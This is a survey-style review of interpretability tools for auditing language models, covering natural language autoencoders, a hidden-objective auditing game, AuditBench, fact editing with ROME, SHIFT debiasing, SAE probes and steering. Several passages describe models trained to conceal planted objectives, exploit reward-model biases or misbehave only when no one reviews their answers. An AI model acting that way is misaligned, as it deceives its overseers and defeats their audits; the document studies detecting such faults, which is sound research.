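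An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation, so training begins with examples. The researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would need to keep track of there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The unexplained share of the activations' variation fell from 60–70% after training on the examples to 20–40% after reinforcement learning.

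This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true. The two networks could even have developed a private code that looks like English. To test for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

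NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, an NLA quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the text. The descriptions are more reliable on general themes than on details, and claims that recur at several neighboring positions are also more reliable. The rate of false claims didn't fall with training.

### The same hidden objective without the training data

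Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on the model from the 2025 game. They used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because Sonnet 4.6 had no knowledge of the earlier game. They trained both the NLA and a competing SAE on generic text without the synthetic documents. The agent won if it established that the model connected its odd behaviors with known errors in reward models.

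In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and applied the NLA to the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions called the chocolate an example of a known reward-model bias.

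This is better evidence for a white-box tool than anything in the original game, because the comparison included an SAE and the tool succeeded where data access had previously seemed essential. But the agent still failed in at least 85% of its audits.

When the agent had access to training data, the results depended on which data it could search. NLAs improved its chances of success when it could search all the data. When it could search only the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents, it did well with ordinary search alone, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with only this text did better than agents with all the data. The agents tended to assume that a model's bad behavior came from the later stages of training, and looked there if they could. Telling the agent to search the pretraining text first would have been an easier alternative to training an NLA.

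The test may have favored the NLA, partly because the researchers applied it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. The output of NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

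The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the synthetic documents. This advantage is legitimate, since any auditor with the weights could do the same, but it makes it unclear how much of a description comes from the activation and how much from what the verbalizer had already learned. One test would be to give the verbalizer activations from a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that wasn't trained on the documents and see whether it still wrote about reward models.

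The researchers also extended the grading rubric because they thought the earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then kept it fixed. The change seems reasonable, but it would have helped NLAs more than data search.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs require a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Applying an NLA to every position becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and the transcripts in real audits are often longer. The researchers also describe the verbalizer as a black box, since nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They suspect that some information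 can't be put into words. A model with a planted trojan might be unable to describe its own trigger, even if another white-box method could detect it.

### Later tests of natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this from a similar method by Chalnev. The descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better.

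An auditor can tolerate some false descriptions if the tool leads to a fault they can confirm another way. In the game, the researchers knew the planted objective and could check the agent's conclusion. In a real audit, a convincing but false description might lead people to look for a motive that doesn't exist.

Researchers outside the original team have mostly used a simpler kind of secret, a word that a "taboo" model has learned to hint at without ever saying. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs trained for four ordinary models to 12 taboo versions of them and reports that the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned copy of a familiar model may therefore not need to train a new NLA. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez,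 Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between a taboo model's activations and those of its original, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

These results show that NLAs can work on models they weren't trained for, but they don't replicate the audit. A taboo model's hints are visible in the conversation, so an obvious baseline is to show that conversation to a good language model and ask it to guess the word. An NLA that merely rewrites the nearby text could also succeed without revealing anything hidden.

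In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to measure knowledge that a model has but can't report. Their study wasn't independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method, and Bazzani did the research in an Anthropic program. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But when both read only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen. Someone who only wanted to know the writer's native language could therefore use a stronger model, but the NLA can help show what Qwen had picked up.

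Scores on all their tests improved greatly during the first 100 of 500 training steps. Their most worrying finding is that scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model had solved a math problem then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. An engineer who trained an NLA for the best possible reconstructions might therefore end up with a worse auditing tool. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalized false ones.

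Researchers at Anthropic also tested whether white-box tools help predict how a change to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. They showed an AI agent a transcript and a claim about the effect of a particular edit, and asked whether the claim was true. Agents that also had an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle did no better than an agent with the transcript alone.

### What an overall ranking of tools means

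AuditBench's overall success rates are averages over four groups of 14 models, one for each combination of planting and concealment methods. Each group counts for a quarter of a tool's overall score because the researchers trained the same number of models for each. These weights aren't estimates of how often real faults resemble each kind.

With equal weights, white-box tools make almost no difference on average. If the benchmark had included only supervised concealment training, they would have improved on chat by about three points, and the researchers might have recommended them. With only KTO, they would have lowered the success rate by three to four points.

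The winner's rank also depends on the mix of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with supervised concealment and 82.6% of those with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of audits of models trained on conversations. It probably did better on the document-trained models because a model trained on documents about its own behavior tends to produce similar text when asked to continue a document. A real model with an undiscovered fault is unlikely to have been trained on 40,000 documents describing that fault.

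Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. White-box tools did best on document-trained models with supervised concealment, but scaffolded tools beat them even there. On conversation-trained models with KTO, which were the hardest to audit, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble. An auditor who has some idea how a fault could have arisen should look at the results for the most similar group rather than the overall average.

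In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten black-box attacks based on prefilling and unusual personas couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls. The researchers then fine-tuned a small, random share of each model's adjustable parameters on examples that showed the bad behavior openly. The models that already had the behavior learned to show it more readily than the controls. The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their original model, though the researchers had first selected models that displayed their planted behavior clearly.

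This method doesn't explain anything about a model's internals, so it is another alternative to interpretability tools. The auditor has to suspect a particular behavior and write examples of it, whereas AuditBench's agent had to work out for itself what to suspect. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so nobody knows where it would rank.

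## Detecting and editing known behaviors

An auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model before anyone can fix it. In much everyday work, the engineer already knows the target, such as an outdated fact, a bias that users have complained about, or a kind of request the model should refuse. These tasks are easier to score than an audit. They also suit ordinary methods, because anyone who can name a behavior can usually write a prompt about it or collect training examples of it.

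### Locating a fact and rewriting it

A language model usually completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where a model stores such a fact and whether they could replace it there.

They located facts with causal tracing, which runs the model three times. On the first run, the researchers record every activation while the model reads the prompt normally. On the second, they add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", so that it mostly fails to answer "Seattle". On the third, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation, at a single token and layer, and let the model finish. The effect of that activation is

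effect = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

A large effect means the activation carries much of what the model needs for its answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, recovered 6.6 points there, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens.

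From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers work like a lookup table, where the key is a representation of the subject and the value is what the model has memorized about it. Their editing method, ROME, applies this idea by treating one weight matrix W as a memory that returns the value Wk for the key k, and rewriting the value for a single key.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* by averaging the activations for "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

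Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the new fact is in the table. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which the formula keeps small for typical keys.

The researchers built a dataset of 21,919 false statements called CounterFact to test the method. A good edit makes the model prefer the new answer, also when someone rephrases the question, and leaves similar subjects alone. After moving the Space Needle, for instance, the model should not move other Seattle landmarks to Paris. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates, which is low if any of them is low. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

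| Method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects unaffected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer with a limit on the changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the edit) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
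| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME scored 91.5 and the best baseline 68.7. These are large margins over serious alternatives, but Meng and colleagues designed both ROME and the dataset, and ROME only about matched its rivals on an older benchmark. Knowledge neurons, the other interpretability-based method in the table, hardly changed the model's answers. ROME's practical use is also limited because it edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model that has learned that the Space Needle is in Paris may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a way to study how models store facts.

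"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports that edits worked best at roughly the tokens and layers that causal tracing had identified. It presents this result as evidence for its account of where and how a model stores facts.

### Whether the location mattered

That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made it fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but causal tracing located many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should have been less successful at editing those facts at layer 6.

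The tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The researchers measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

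Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because tracing has little variation to explain when nearly every edit succeeds. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble it, where the editor had to make the model answer correctly despite the noise. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

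An edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME is well suited to making such a change because it searches directly for a value of v\* that produces the new answer. Its success shows that the search found such a value. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, so edits that work throughout the middle of the network don't contradict them. However, edits that work almost everywhere can't confirm that tracing found the right place.

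This is a problem for a common way of validating explanations. In Casper's dog neuron example, he was satisfied once removing the neuron had the predicted effect. A careful researcher would also make the same kind of edit somewhere that should be irrelevant according to the explanation. If that works just as well, the first edit gives no evidence about where the behavior is located, even if the edit was useful.

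Hase and colleagues think causal tracing correctly shows where the network carries information, but that the best place to intervene is a separate question. Tracing also identified the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. For an engineer who wants to change a fact, ROME's scores are the same whichever account of storage is true. But someone who hoped to use the account for another purpose, such as checking that a model has truly forgotten a dangerous fact, has much less to rely on.

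### Removing a gender bias with SHIFT

A classifier can also learn to rely on something it should ignore. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case using professional biographies. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so either profession or gender could be used to predict the labels. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

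Their method, SHIFT, starts with SAEs trained on many parts of the model. A program estimates how much the classifier's performance depends on each SAE unit. It uses gradients to approximate the effect of setting each unit to zero, because there are far too many units to rerun the model for each one. This identified 67 influential units. A person looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including units that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. The researchers set those 55 to zero, and optionally trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

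| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (ideally 50%) | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

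The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier gets wrong most often. Concept bottleneck probing, the main competitor, limits a classifier to information about how strongly a text relates to each concept on a list. SHIFT clearly beat it and nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. SAEs also did better than neurons. The researchers gave up on having a person choose the neurons because essentially none were interpretable, and even choosing them with the help of balanced labels worked badly.

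*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 post, tested the missing baseline of deleting the gendered words. It removed pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the rest. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, practically the same as SHIFT with further training. That classifier read layer 1 of the model. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5%. Choosing the layer by looking at the balanced test data would give word deletion an unfair advantage. But even 86.5% is close to SHIFT's 88.5% before further training, and deleting words takes almost no effort.

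The post also suggests why the two methods do about equally well. Ten of the 55 units belong to the SAE at the start of the network, where the activations represent little more than the individual words. Removing only those ten gave 72.3% in the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%. So SHIFT may have been deleting gendered words in a more laborious way, in which case it could fail on biases that don't depend on particular words.

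One commenter accepted this criticism but pointed out that SHIFT can still expose a bias nobody has noticed, whereas a person deleting words has to know which ones to delete. This argument is part of a wider proposal that SAEs are better suited to unknown concepts than to known ones. The biographies are a poor test of that proposal, because anyone who read a dozen would notice that all the nurses were women.

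### Training guided by what a tool finds

Training the classifier further on the same biased biographies, with the gender units fixed at zero, raised accuracy in the worst group from 76.0% to 89.0%. These biographies had taught the classifier to rely on gender, and more training on them could have taught it to do so again from whatever traces of gender remained. Instead, the training apparently improved the classifier's use of the signals that were left.

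This is a small example of interpretability-guided training, in which developers use what a tool finds to influence what a model learns. Marks and colleagues had in mind the more important application of making chatbots less sycophantic. A reward model may learn to favor what pleases human raters over what is correct, and their ratings alone may not distinguish the two. Removing the reward model's units for flattery might therefore produce a less sycophantic chatbot. When *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* appeared, its author hadn't seen anyone try this. The post describes later research on similar methods, by Karvonen and colleagues and by Casademunt and colleagues, as promising, with more complex datasets but still fairly toy settings.

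Companies that sell or develop interpretability tools have an interest in showing that the tools improve training, so their results need the same baselines as anyone else's. For a known behavior, the first baseline is to remove the offending examples from the training data or add better ones, as Bob did in Casper's parable. The evaluation also has to be independent of the tool. Suppose developers train a model until a probe for deception stops responding. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped representing deception in the form that the probe detects, and the probe can't distinguish the two. A behavioral test on prompts that weren't used in training would be more convincing.

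### Detecting harmful requests

If SAE units match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should be hard to fool. An ordinary linear probe can draw on every number in the activations, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector that uses only a handful of units for danger or violence should avoid those patterns. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) tested this idea on the practical problem of recognizing when a user is asking for something harmful.

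They collected harmful and harmless prompts and trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They used 4,046 prompts for training. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent framings the detectors hadn't seen.

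The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single SAE unit was much worse. Detectors with more units nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than it did on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspected that the SAEs' training data had included too little conversation, so they trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

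Another experiment helps explain the gap. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it lowered the score by 0.048, or by 0.039 with an SAE trained further on chat data. The SAE was evidently discarding information that a detector needs in new situations. The researchers also considered a less damaging explanation for the SAE detectors' failure, that harmful intent is not a combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then do badly here. But this would still limit the usefulness of SAEs, because people want to detect many things as complicated as harmful intent.

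The experiment put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better, and Smith and colleagues had already used SAEs to improve the data the probe learned from. While inspecting the SAE units that best separated the two kinds of prompt, they found one that responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences from the data so that the probe would not learn them. They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets without using SAEs, so the advantage may be mostly convenience.

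The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs afterwards, though it cited several studies besides its own as reasons.

### Scarce, unbalanced and faulty data

Kantamneni and colleagues degraded the data in their 113 detection tasks to give SAE probes a better chance to help, since the probes had little chance when data was plentiful and balanced. If SAEs have already separated a model's concepts, they should be most valuable when there are too few examples to work out which parts of the activations matter.

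To build an SAE probe, the researchers compared the average activation of each unit on examples with and without the property. They kept the 16 or 128 units with the largest difference and fitted a simple classifier to those. They then varied one difficulty at a time:

- the number of training examples, from 2 to 1,024
- the share of examples that had the property, from 5% to 95%
- the share of training labels that were wrong, from none to half

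SAEs did not bring a meaningful improvement on average in any setting. The selection procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 of the 113 tasks under some conditions, but they weren't better on the test data. The researchers repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to check whether the result was specific to Gemma.

They also tested eight tasks on unfamiliar inputs, for example by changing the language of the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generalized better than the SAE probe, which agrees with DeepMind's finding. They examined eight units in an SAE probe for the phrase "living room". One responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the unit that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC on unfamiliar inputs by 0.024. People can see and remove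 a bad unit in an SAE probe this way, which is harder with a linear probe, but SAE probes still generalized worse overall.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. An apparent exception came from Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The advantage came from combining evidence across a whole prompt rather than reading only its end. Kantamneni and colleagues then matched this kind of result with probes that use attention to combine the evidence.

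### Steering against a prompt

Detection only requires reading the activations, but many people hoped to use SAEs to control models. *AxBench*, a benchmark from Stanford (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), compared SAEs with the obvious alternatives. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2, taking the concepts from labels that other researchers had given to SAE units for those models. This should have favored SAEs, since every concept came with its own unit.

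The benchmark scores steering on ordinary instructions. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks for a recipe, a good answer mentions the bridge and is still a recipe. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and one that contains no recipe scores 0. A method that turns one unit up until the model writes only about the bridge would therefore score badly. The researchers chose the steering strength using half the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

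Simply prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs were not competitive. They also did worse than a very simple kind of steering called difference-in-means, which uses the direction

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

Unlike SAEs, this method needs labeled examples, but the researchers used only 144 per concept. At the prices they report, generating those with a commercial language model cost less than a cent per concept. An engineer who can name a concept can therefore get a better direction cheaply, without training an SAE.

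Difference-in-means also outperformed SAEs on detection. The detection test included misleading examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The best all-round interpretability method was ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering and was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. The researchers introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper, and some of them had invented representation finetuning, which it builds on, so an independent test would be valuable.

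Prompting has an advantage on this benchmark that it may not have elsewhere, because models readily follow requests like mentioning a bridge. Wu and colleagues note that users can get around prompts and fine-tuning with jailbreaks. A company that wants a model to keep refusing under pressure cares more about resistance to jailbreaks than about how well the model mentions a bridge, and the benchmark doesn't measure that resistance.

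### The rebuttal of 2026

An SAE unit's automatic label usually describes the texts that activate the unit, which may differ from what the unit does when amplified. Some of the poor results could therefore come from using the wrong unit for a concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued this idea in what they call a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They selected and labeled units with a supervised procedure and found that SAEs then performed nearly as well as LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark. They also found that an SAE with more units active at once could steer well, although earlier research had linked successful steering to having few active.

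This is a real improvement, and it suggests that the units were better than their labels, but it changes the practical conclusion less. The procedure only nearly matches LoRA, and prompting had outperformed every kind of fine-tuning in the original comparison. It also uses supervision, so it gives up part of what distinguished SAEs from methods that need labeled data. Engineers who already have an SAE for a model now have a better way to use it, but there is little reason to train one just for steering toward concepts they can name.

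Another result from 2026 suggests a deeper problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, so their output could be checked against those features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to break into features than this data, but the result is worrying because researchers had spent years improving SAEs largely by measuring how well they reconstructed activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* had already warned that this measure might be a poor guide to usefulness.

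### What a linear probe's success shows

In these comparisons, linear probes, which are also a white-box method, repeatedly beat SAEs at detection. Researchers have long used probes to study what models represent, and Wu and colleagues describe them as a popular interpretability method. So when Smith and colleagues report that probes beat SAEs, it is unclear whether the result counts for or against interpretability.

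A probe explains very little about a model. The engineer supplies the concept and the labels, and a standard algorithm fits the weights. Gemma's probe for harmful intent is a list of a few thousand weights that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't show which parts of a prompt triggered it or whether the model uses the same information. If interpretability was supposed to help people control models better by first understanding them, the probe's success is no evidence that it does.

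But it does provide evidence that access to a model's internals is useful. Gemma's activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even when the requests contained jailbreaks that weren't in the probe's training data. This suggests that such jailbreaks don't work by preventing the model from detecting harm. The activations still contain that information, though the model may comply anyway, and someone trying to prevent jailbreaks could use it.

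For the usefulness test, whether a probe counts as interpretability matters less than what someone claims a method can do. A developer who wants to flag dangerous requests should use whatever detects them best at an acceptable cost. A researcher who seeks funding to decompose a model into concepts is promising more than a probe delivers, and should have to show that the decomposition outperforms one. If the probe's success counted as a success for interpretability in general, the results of a cheap, opaque method could be used to justify spending on an expensive one that performed worse.

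The experiments above mostly compare the probe with SAEs and other ways of reading activations, but a developer could instead use a second language model to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless. This black-box method can also give reasons for its classifications. The probe's likely advantage is that it needs less compute, since the model computes the activations anyway and the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications for each token it reads. Smith and colleagues expect probes to be useful for monitoring advanced models for this reason. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of compute and compare how many harmful requests each catches at the same rate of false alarms. A developer could also use the probe to screen every prompt and pass only the suspicious ones to the language model. The probe would then be useful if the combination beat the language model alone.

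## Finding failures nobody planted

Ordinary methods usually work well once an engineer can name a fault. The worst surprises come from faults that nobody has thought to name, so a tool that found those would be worth more than one that did slightly better on known concepts. It would also be much harder to evaluate than a tool that looks for planted faults, because nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has. If a tool finds six, those might be all of them or a small fraction.

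### Counting failures without an answer key

A tool can't have a success rate when nobody knows the total, but researchers can still measure its yield:

yield = confirmed new failures / effort

A failure should count as confirmed only if it appears in the model's behavior on fresh inputs, without using the tool. It should count as new only if it was not on a list of known and suspected problems that the developers wrote before the search. Failures with the same cause should count as one. Otherwise, someone who found that a model mishandles web addresses could claim a separate failure for every address. Effort should include training the tool and investigating false leads. Someone other than the tool's makers should decide what counts as a failure and how serious it is.

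The obvious baseline is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model fail, usually by writing difficult prompts. One team would use the tool, another would red-team with the same time and money, and neither would see the other's findings.

With two separate teams, we can also estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. If the red-teamers find 30 failures and the other team finds 20, with 12 on both lists, the total is roughly 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The teams found 38 different failures between them, so about 12 are still missing. But both teams will tend to find the same obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any failure that neither method could detect, so it is closer to a minimum.

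### Cats on envelopes

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, searched for faults in an ImageNet classifier that nobody had tampered with. They used SNAFUE, the search tool that later appeared in the trojan benchmark. A copy/paste attack pastes one ordinary photo into another so that the network gives the result a particular wrong label. The researchers knew of nine successful attacks on ImageNet classifiers, which people had found partly by trial and error. SNAFUE found working versions of all nine without human help.

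For example, to find images that make the network label envelopes "carton", SNAFUE first synthesizes patches that have this effect when added to photos of envelopes. It then looks up natural images that produce similar activations, discards any for which "carton" is already one of the network's ten likeliest labels, and keeps the 300 most similar of the rest. Finally, it pastes each of these into 50 photos of envelopes and selects the ten that work best. The selected images showed cats. In other searches, pictures of young children made the network label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle, and the network confused black and white birds with killer whales.

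The researchers ran this search on 5,000 pairs of labels, pairing each of the 1,000 categories with the five that the network most often confused it with. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% produced the target label at least half the time. For comparison, the researchers also pasted in pieces cut from photos of the target itself, and 10.4% of those did the same. The comparison shows that the natural patches were fairly strong, though the pieces of the target aren't useful for finding faults, since labeling an envelope "carton" is a forgivable mistake when part of a carton is stuck to it. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photos per category, so the researchers apparently scored the patches on the same photos they had used to select them, which would inflate both figures.

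The method did much worse on unrelated categories. The researchers tried to make the network label clothing as traffic objects, because a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian in a similar way. Only 1 of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time.

Casper and colleagues report finding hundreds of vulnerabilities that are easy to describe. These seem to be real discoveries, since it's hard to imagine anyone suspecting that pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope would make a classifier label it a carton. However, SNAFUE only produces a set of ten pictures, and a person has to decide what they have in common. In one set, the pictures shared brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which of these mattered. To confirm that cats cause the envelope error, someone would have to paste in new photos of cats, along with photos of other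 animals for comparison.

The search also took little compute. Testing each of the roughly 265,000 natural images in 50 photos would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair. SNAFUE needed 15,000 runs to test its 300 candidates and roughly 60,000 more to synthesize the patches. A black-box baseline could use the same 75,000 runs to test 1,500 randomly chosen images and keep the best ten. The researchers don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much the activations contributed.

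### What a reward model likes to hear

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs Smith and Jannik Brinkmann looked for exploitable faults in an open reward model with about 7 billion weights. They used SAEs to identify the units that most raised or lowered its scores, guessed what each unit responded to, and wrote new answers to test their guesses.

Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the model was wrong. Adding web addresses lowered the score. These tests didn't need the SAE, so they could expose wrong guesses, and some did. For example, Smith found no way to manipulate the score using units that seemed to respond to famous names and movies. When a trick did work, removing its units usually eliminated only part of the effect, so the explanations were incomplete.

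One reader asked whether this method was better than looking at high-scoring answers, noticing that many contain "thank you", and testing whether adding it raises the score. The reader said AI companies already do the latter and find strong biases, such as a preference for long answers. Smith replied that SAE units could suggest hypotheses and help isolate their effects, but he hadn't run the comparison.

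Another reader searched the human ratings used to train the model. Secure web addresses appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 examples and only in the preferred answer in 199, which probably explains the model's bias against them. This simple count needed no access to the model. But the reader knew what to count because Smith and Brinkmann had already found the problem, so the result doesn't show that someone starting from the data would have thought to check for web addresses.

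*What's In My Human Feedback?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies SAEs to the human ratings themselves, across seven datasets, to look for preferences that nobody specified in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead uses SAEs to detect and reduce a fault named beforehand, which is that judgments change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

### Known and unknown concepts

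SAEs had done poorly at detecting and steering chosen concepts, yet some researchers still found them useful for exploration. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these findings are consistent, because SAEs are relatively weak at acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. The concept is an input to a task like checking whether a text mentions dogs, and an output of a task like finding what popular headlines have in common.

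They suggest a reason for the difference. Probes can use information that an SAE's reconstruction discards, and prompts steer well because developers train models to follow instructions. But an SAE provides a list of concepts worth considering, while a probe or prompt covers only the concept the researcher chose. An unreliable unit causes errors in a detector, but it does less damage in a search, where it only suggests a hypothesis that the researcher can test and reject.

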